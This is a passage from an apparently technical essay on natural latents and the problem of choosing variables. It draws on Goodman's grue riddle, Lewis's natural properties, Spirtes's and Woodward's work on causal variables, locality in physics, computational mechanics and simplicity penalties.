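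### Recoverability without redundancy

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also defines concepts by program length, but with a different structural requirement. A collection of strings forms a "determination" if a short program on a fixed universal machine can recover any one of them from the rest, up to logarithmic terms. In a simple case, the strings are three bits, and the third records whether the first two differ.

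Hu applies this to an agent's whole experience, written as a string A and divided into two concepts B and C. The three strings must form a determination, and the best division has the least excess information:

Δ = K(B) + K(C) − K(A)

The excess is large if B and C repeat each other or contain material that isn't in A. Minimizing it prevents a concept from being split across B and C. Each new piece of experience should go to the concept that describes it most briefly.

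These requirements don't lead two agents to the same concepts. If A is a string of a million random bits, one can cut it at almost any point into two pieces, B and C. Either piece can be recovered from A and the other piece, and the excess is close to zero, so nearly a million divisions are about equally good. Hu proves that the number of divisions with an excess of at most L bits is no more than about 2ᴸ times a power of K(A). This bound is finite but still allows many divisions. To settle on the same one, the agents need a shared procedure for growing concepts and a small example, or seed, to start from.

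Hu's theory and the program-length version of natural latents both use Kolmogorov complexity, but only natural latents guarantee a match. Natural latents must be recoverable from each of several given strings separately, which rules out arbitrary cuts.

The same requirement also helps with the instability of the sufficient statistic. For the record of a million tosses with 900,000 heads, a 100-bit penalty on the other models was enough to make the whole 469,000-bit record count as structure. Suppose we instead cut the record in half and look for a string that satisfies mediation and redundancy over the two halves. The whole record now fails by far more than 100 bits, because describing one half takes about 234,500 bits, and describing it by way of the whole record takes twice as many. The measure is still program length, and agents still need similar machines, but what they agree on no longer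 depends on a near tie between two total description lengths.

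## Attempts to justify one choice of variables over another

Whether mediation and redundancy hold is definite once the variables are fixed, but neither condition determines which variables to start from. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a version of this problem, which at first concerned ordinary words rather than random variables.

### Grue, natural properties and causal variables

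In 1954 Nelson Goodman asked why finding many green emeralds is evidence that all emeralds are green. He invented the word "grue" to describe a thing that is green if someone examines it before a certain future time t, and blue if nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, it equally supports predicting that the next emerald first examined after t will be green and that it will be blue.

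Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on the language someone starts with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. The obvious complaint against "grue" is that its definition in English mentions a date, while "green" doesn't need one. But let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue" with the colors swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

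| Examined before t? | Color | Grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen |
| No | Green | Bleen |
| No | Blue | Grue |

For things that are either green or blue, a thing is grue exactly when "Is it green?" and "Did someone examine it before t?" have the same answer. Grue is therefore a recoding that mixes color with date of examination. Grueness and date together contain the same information as color and date together, just as a bit A and a record of whether A equals B contain the same information as A and B.

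Natural latents avoid one form of Goodman's grue riddle. Let X₁ be the color of an emerald examined before time t and X₂ the color of one examined after t. Each variable has a fixed date, so a speaker who uses "grue" only renames the values of X₂, and the natural latent stays the same. But the riddle still applies to the agent's probabilities. An agent who is sure that the two colors match has an exact natural latent, the common color. An agent who is sure that green before t goes with blue after t, and blue with green, also has one, which is whether the emeralds are grue. Both latents satisfy redundancy and conditional independence, so these conditions give no reason to prefer the first agent's probabilities to the second's.

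In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so sharing a property doesn't make them similar. "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well," he writes. Natural latents have the same problem, since any property true of half of a set of equally likely states can be a natural latent if the states are suitably split into variables. Lewis's solution was to single out a few properties as natural. These account for real similarities and for what things can cause.

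According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis and his followers regard naturalness as objective, so that green would be more natural than grue even if intelligent life had never existed. If they are right, naturalness could help explain why different minds have similar concepts. For example, the entry says that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. Some philosophers reply that the distinction between natural and unnatural properties projects human concerns onto the world.

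The philosopher James Woodward has raised the same question about causal models. In his theory, interventionism, X causes Y if, roughly, some intervention on X would change Y. He points out that researchers who describe the same system with different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what, and argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal explanation.

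Peter Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a simple example. Two particles have independent, normally distributed positions P₁ and P₂ on a line, each with variance 1. Someone could describe the same particles with the variables

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

Either pair can be calculated from the other. P₁ and P₂ share no information, so their natural latent is trivial. C and D have a correlation of 0.8 and share about 0.74 bits. Nearly everyone would say the positions are the right variables, but it is hard to give a reason that doesn't already assume this.

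### Agents who already share a split

Perhaps agents don't need to justify their choice of variables if they all make the same one. The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the split, not to have the correct one. People have similar eyes and ears and read the same kinds of instruments, so they mostly divide a scene into the same variables. On this view, the theorem explains the rest of their agreement.

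Goodman's own solution to his riddle was similar. People have made many predictions, successful or not, with "green" or other words for the same things, and hardly any with "grue". Goodman therefore calls "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he chooses the one with better entrenched words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this makes the choice essentially a matter of which language people have used.

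But then a community with a long history of using "grue" would be just as justified in its predictions. Shared access explains only why similar agents converge, and Wentworth and Lorell also want their theory to cover neural networks and future scientists, whose data may be divided very differently. The explanation may also be circular. *Condensation* notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them, so if people agree on the division because they have the same concepts, the division can't explain why they have those concepts.

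Defenders can reply that the agents need to share very little. A bat and a person perceive a room differently, but both can distinguish what is at one end from what is at the other. If they can identify the same two variables and assign them the same probabilities, the theorem applies, no matter how different their other concepts are.

This reply is convincing for agents who can inspect the same things, but identifying the same objects isn't always enough. Wentworth and Lorell raise the case of a customer who sorts drinks by color and a bartender who sorts them by alcohol content. The customer asks for a blue drink and gets a pink one of the right strength. If each recorded only the feature they cared about, they would agree on the list of drinks but have different given variables.

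### Locality in physics

Physics gives a reason to prefer some variables over others that doesn't depend on the agents. Interactions take place at particular locations and spread at a limited speed, so different regions of space can change separately. This favors variables that each describe one region. It also favors dividing a gas into chunks over putting all the particles' positions in one variable and all their velocities in another, since a particle's position and velocity are both facts about what is happening in the same place.

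In Spirtes's example, suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 is a single local action, and it changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C alone is harder. Lowering it from 7 to 4 while D stays at 8 requires moving the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4 at the same moment. Spirtes observes that no mechanism could do this reliably for distant particles without a faster-than-light signal.

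The mathematics alone would not show this difference. For someone who uses C and D, moving one particle is the complicated action, because it changes both variables. The asymmetry comes entirely from the particles being in different places.

Spirtes doubts that locality justifies a choice of variables outside physics. IQ and an authoritarian personality can belong to the same person, and a country's GDP and inflation rate don't occupy separate regions. He also points out that predictions about a manipulation hold even if it happens by coincidence, so a manipulation can be meaningful even if nobody can perform it reliably. Locality also often permits several splits, including both of the earlier ways to cut a video in two, by time and by side of the screen.

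A defender could reply that psychological and economic variables are summaries of many local ones. This is plausible, but locality doesn't determine which of the many possible summaries to use.

The argument also assumes that physical space is given. In quantum mechanics, the possible states of a system form a single abstract space, and dividing the system into parts means writing this abstract space as a product of smaller ones. This can be done in infinitely many ways. Physicists have tried to pick one using only the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines the system's energy levels and how the system changes over time.

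In 2017 Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard argued that a quantum system's list of energy levels is often enough to determine how it divides into parts. They looked for divisions in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. Most lists of energy levels allow no such division, and those that allow one usually allow only one. For example, ten spins (the simplest quantum systems) have 1,024 energy levels, but if each spin interacts only with its neighbors in a row, about 110 adjustable numbers determine all of them. So few numbers can't produce most lists of 1,024 levels, and a second, unrelated division would fit the same list only by a remarkable coincidence.

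Such coincidences occur in a standard model of a one-dimensional magnet, which looks equally local whether one treats the spins or the boundaries between opposite spins as its parts. A boundary exists wherever two neighboring spins differ, so the boundary description is related to the spin description much as "grue" is to "green".

Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh proposed a different criterion in 2020. They look for a division into a system and its environment in which the system behaves almost classically, meaning that its states stay close to definite trajectories and do not quickly become entangled with the environment. The best division minimizes a combination of the two departures from this behavior, so the method also requires choosing how to combine them.

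Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica objected in 2021 that no criterion of this kind can select a unique division. If one division meets the criterion, so does any division obtained from it by a transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, such as the change the system undergoes in an hour. Relative to the new division, however, the present state looks like the state at another time. This resembles Müller's argument that relabelling leaves the network of emulations unchanged. One can answer that both divisions have the same kinds of parts and the same laws, so the Hamiltonian may still determine what kinds of parts there are. Even then, the result would be a list of elementary parts, which someone would still have to group into chunks, organisms or economies.

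### Latents that survive many splits

If no split is privileged, an agent could prefer latents that reappear under many splits. Some defenders of natural latents argue similarly that dogs form much the same cluster whether one compares their genomes, fur or barks. Two people who cut a gas into chunks at different places will likewise find the same temperature, which is useful because locality alone doesn't determine where to cut.

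A computer memory shows how the preference could work. Suppose the memory stores the bit A in 20 cells and an independent bit B in two, and a coin toss assigns each cell to one of two given variables. Both variables then contain A unless all 20 of its cells are assigned to the same variable, which happens about once in 500,000 assignments. Both contain B only half the time. Stability therefore favors A, because it is stored in more cells.

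One reader objects that the argument about dogs requires someone to know already that genomes, fur and barks are the features to compare, which moves the choice from the objects to their properties. The same objection applies to the memory, because the calculation counted only splits that keep each cell whole. Suppose someone instead records the first copy of each bit and, for each later copy, only whether it matches the one before, much as video compression stores the changes between frames. No information is lost, but A now appears in a single entry, and the entries for its other 19 copies are always "same". Two variables made by dividing up these entries therefore never share A.

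Counting every possible split doesn't help either. In the earlier three-bit example, rearranging the eight states doesn't change the probabilities, and it can turn any of the 35 even divisions into any other. Each division must therefore be the natural latent under the same number of splits, so all 35 tie on stability.

The count changes if we allow only splits that keep the three bits whole. Each bit can go into the first variable, the second or both, which gives 27 splits. The natural latent consists of the bits that went into both. A alone is the natural latent in four of the splits, as is B alone and C alone. The other 32 divisions, including the majority value of the three bits, are never the natural latent, and this difference comes entirely from the restriction to whole bits.

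Stability is still useful as a second filter, but only once a separate argument has established a class of reasonable splits. If physics or shared access provides that class, a latent that holds under most of the splits will suit agents who disagree about the details.

### Deriving the variables from the distribution

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, uses a process's probabilities to group its possible pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might happen next. In 2003 Cosma Shalizi developed a local version for processes that extend over space as well as time. Every point has a past light cone, containing the earlier events that could have influenced it, and a future light cone, containing the later events it could influence. Two past cones belong to the same local causal state if they give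 the same probabilities for the future cone.

Causal states can be compared with natural latents by letting X₁ be the past cone and X₂ the future cone. The causal state is a function of X₁, and it always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because nothing else in X₁ helps to predict X₂. If an exact natural latent exists, the causal state is the same variable, because rows in the same block of the joint distribution table give the same predictions about X₂, and rows in different blocks give different predictions, since their blocks share no columns.

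Without an exact natural latent, the causal state depends on the direction of time. For the two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, the causal state is X₁ if we predict X₂ from X₁, but X₂ if we work backward and predict X₁ from X₂.

Causal states determine how finely a variable distinguishes outcomes, but not always at a useful level of detail. For Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips, each number of heads in the first batch gives a slightly different prediction about the second, so there are 1,001 causal states, with an entropy of 9.97 bits. Knowing the second batch still leaves about 6.1 of these bits uncertain, so the state is far from redundant. Merging states with nearly equal predictions would help, but someone would have to decide how close the predictions must be.

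Shalizi's construction takes the split as an input, since it needs a set of locations, a limit on how fast influences spread and a direction of time. If each location instead held a mixture of data from all over the system, the light cones would have to be much larger, and the states would change. The method therefore still depends on an appeal to physics, though it makes that appeal more precise.

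One could also try to find the positions by looking for variables that are independent of each other. In Spirtes's example, this favors the positions over C and D, but the sum and difference of the two positions are also independent, as are infinitely many other pairs. Spirtes notes that the same is true of every linear system with normally distributed variables, whereas in linear systems with other distributions one can always find one set of independent variables.

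Coin flips show the same contrast. Let A and B be independent flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let M record whether they match. If both coins are fair, M is also independent of A and of B, which gives three equally good pairs. If A and B are each 1 with probability 0.6, A and M share 0.028 bits of information, and A and B are the only independent pair, apart from renamings. But if the probability is 0.51, A and M share only 0.0003 bits, and an agent that ignores errors of that size again has three candidate pairs.

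In 2024, Scott Garrabrant, Eisenstat and other colleagues introduced factored space models, which develop this idea into a theory of causation. In these models, the set of possible states is a product of independent factors, and every variable is a function of the state. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are A and B, the history of A is {A}, while the history of M is {A, B}. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, which is true exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. A and M are independent when both bits are fair, but they are not structurally independent because their histories share the factor A.

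The theory allows one variable to be a function of others, so it suits variables at several levels of abstraction. Causal graphs handle such cases badly, because their rules for reading off independence can fail when some variables determine others. But the factors still have to be given or inferred from patterns of independence, and even a correct list of factors doesn't determine the given variables. In the three-bit example, every split used the same factors A, B and C, but the natural latents differed.

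No rule based on the probabilities alone could choose between A and B there either. Swapping A and B leaves the probability of every state unchanged but turns one split into the other, so the rule would have to rank the two splits equally. Real distributions are seldom so symmetrical, so this approach might still find the factors of a particular system, but it doesn't explain why an agent should bundle them in one way rather than another.

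### Penalizing contrived recodings

The contrived splits in these examples have long descriptions, so we could try to rule them out by preferring the simplest splits. We would measure the complexity of each split by the length of the shortest program that computes its variables from the state. There are more than 10³⁰⁶ ways to halve the states of ten bits, and a typical one takes about 1,019 bits to specify, while "the first bit" takes only a few on any ordinary machine.

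Favoring divisions with short descriptions works well against the worst cases. No machine has more than 2⁷⁰⁰ programs shorter than 700 bits, so on every machine, fewer than one division in 10⁹⁵ has a description that short, and the rest are contrived.

Which few variables count as simple depends on the language. A machine with "grue" built in can express it with a single symbol and needs a longer program for "green". With three bits, a program needs just over 5 bits to pick out one of the 35 divisions, so changing the machine can rank them in any order. The penalty therefore depends on the choice of reference machine and is ambiguous by the same constant as program length.

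Lewis ran into the same difficulty when he defined laws of nature as the axioms of the system of truths that best combines simplicity with strength. Someone could invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where a complicated theory is true, and replace the theory with the single axiom "everything is F". To prevent this, Lewis requires that the basic vocabulary refer only to perfectly natural properties. He admits that defining simplicity remains hard, but thinks it would be impossible without a privileged vocabulary.

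In effect, Lewis chooses a reference machine and leaves physicists to discover its basic instructions. He later measured the naturalness of other properties by how short and simple their definitions are in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theodore Sider's objection that properties such as green and grue may have only infinitely long definitions in that vocabulary, which would make them all equally unnatural.

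Pruss (2021) argues that ranking predicates by the length of their physical definitions can also favor a contrived predicate over a natural one. "Green" is complicated to define physically, because an object's color depends on the light it emits and reflects under normal conditions. "Eblack", Pruss's term for "emits no visible light", is much simpler. Something is "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is eblack, or exists wholly after 2100 and is "ewhite", meaning that it emits white light. "Eblite" is as contrived as "grue", but its physical definition is shorter than that of "green".

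Lewis could answer that the real competitor of "eblite" is "eblack", which is simpler still, so nobody has to predict that emeralds will glow after 2100. This works for the comparison between those two hypotheses, but not for a general ranking of variables by length of definition, which would still put eblite above green.

A ranking based on physics could also depend on facts that agents don't know. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" referred to two different minerals. Jade is therefore a less natural property than it seemed, but this fact can't explain how people formed the concept before his discovery.

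Simplicity can also be measured by the causal model that the variables produce, instead of by program length. In one of Spirtes's examples, A influences B and nothing else connects them. Mixing A and B into two new variables produces a model in which each new variable influences the other and their noise is correlated. When Spirtes wrote, no known algorithm could reliably discover models with both complications. So the "wrong" variables can make a simple system very hard to learn about.

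Counting arrows and loops has the advantage of not requiring a programming language, but it can rank different choices of variables equally. For example, a model needs no arrows between the two particles' positions, or between the sum and difference of those positions. *Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's translations to linear causal models in general and examines how far a preference for simpler models can help select the variables. It also considers how the possibility of intervening can help, which leads to a different view of what variables are for.

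### Variables that answer to purposes

The arguments so far are attempts to find a split into variables that is correct for every purpose. Many philosophers of science deny that there has to be one. On their view, variables are good or bad for a purpose, such as predicting an outcome or changing it.

Total cholesterol is the standard example of an unsuitable variable. In the simplified version that philosophers use, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, so raising total cholesterol by the same amount is harmful if done through LDL and beneficial if done through HDL. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* generalizes from such cases that a variable is suitable if setting it to a given value has the same effect however that value is produced at a lower level. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* likewise treats total cholesterol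 as unsuitable as a cause of heart disease, because manipulating it is ambiguous.

Which variable meets the criterion depends on the outcome being studied. If another disease depended only on total cholesterol, that would be the right variable for studying it. The choice also depends on a lower-level model, since LDL itself can change through many different arrangements of atoms. That lower-level model needs suitable variables too, and the essay on causal models ends the regress by starting from a model people already trust, such as one from physics or computation.

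An experiment can miss the ambiguity. Let M again record whether two bits, A and B, match. Flipping either A or B changes M, but the two actions may have different consequences. Spirtes points out that neither is the more natural way to change M, and that a randomized experiment would not reveal that there are two ways.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that interventionism doesn't effectively restrict which variables one may use, and so can't show, as some of its supporters claim it can, that the relatively abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best. Woodward answers that the relevant purposes are broad, such as causal explanation, rather than the preferences of individual researchers. Once the purpose is clear, the system determines which variables serve it. *Variable relativity of causation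 is good* (2022) goes further and defends Woodward's original definition of causation, which was relative to a set of variables, on the grounds that interventionism aims at concepts useful for reasoning about manipulation. Woodward had later removed this relativity from his most general notion of cause.

Purposes also matter for natural latents. One reader of the theory gives the example of a rigid gear. Someone who sees part of the gear can predict how the rest will move, which is the kind of redundancy the theory looks for. The same rigidity makes the gear useful, because pushing one tooth turns the whole wheel. This reader considers what an agent can do with information more central to abstraction than what the agent can predict from it. The word "stop" is useful because other people react to it, and this is hard to see from what its many different sound waves have in common.

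A reviewer of the program-length version of natural latents argues that real categories are partly value-laden, because agents care more about some features than others, depending on their preferences and on the laws of their universe. Condensation can include such preferences in the choice of given variables, which Demski thinks of as questions of interest. But agents with different interests may then start from different questions, in which case the theorems no longer guarantee that their concepts match.

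The arbitrariness may be limited, because different goals often require the same information. A cook, a chemist and someone trying to keep warm all need to know the temperature, for different reasons. If most goals in an environment depend on the same few variables, agents with different values could still choose similar splits. However, whether most goals share variables in this way is an empirical question about goals and environments, and neither mediation nor redundancy implies that they do.

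The reviewer doubts that a theory at this level of abstraction can represent values, but suggests that rate–distortion theory might help. This branch of information theory deals with how many bits a description needs if it may contain errors up to some limit, and the user decides how serious each error is. Suppose two cocktails differ only in whether they contain almond syrup. For a customer with a nut allergy, that bit matters more than everything else about the drink, but in the redundancy error it has the same weight as a bit about the color of the straw.
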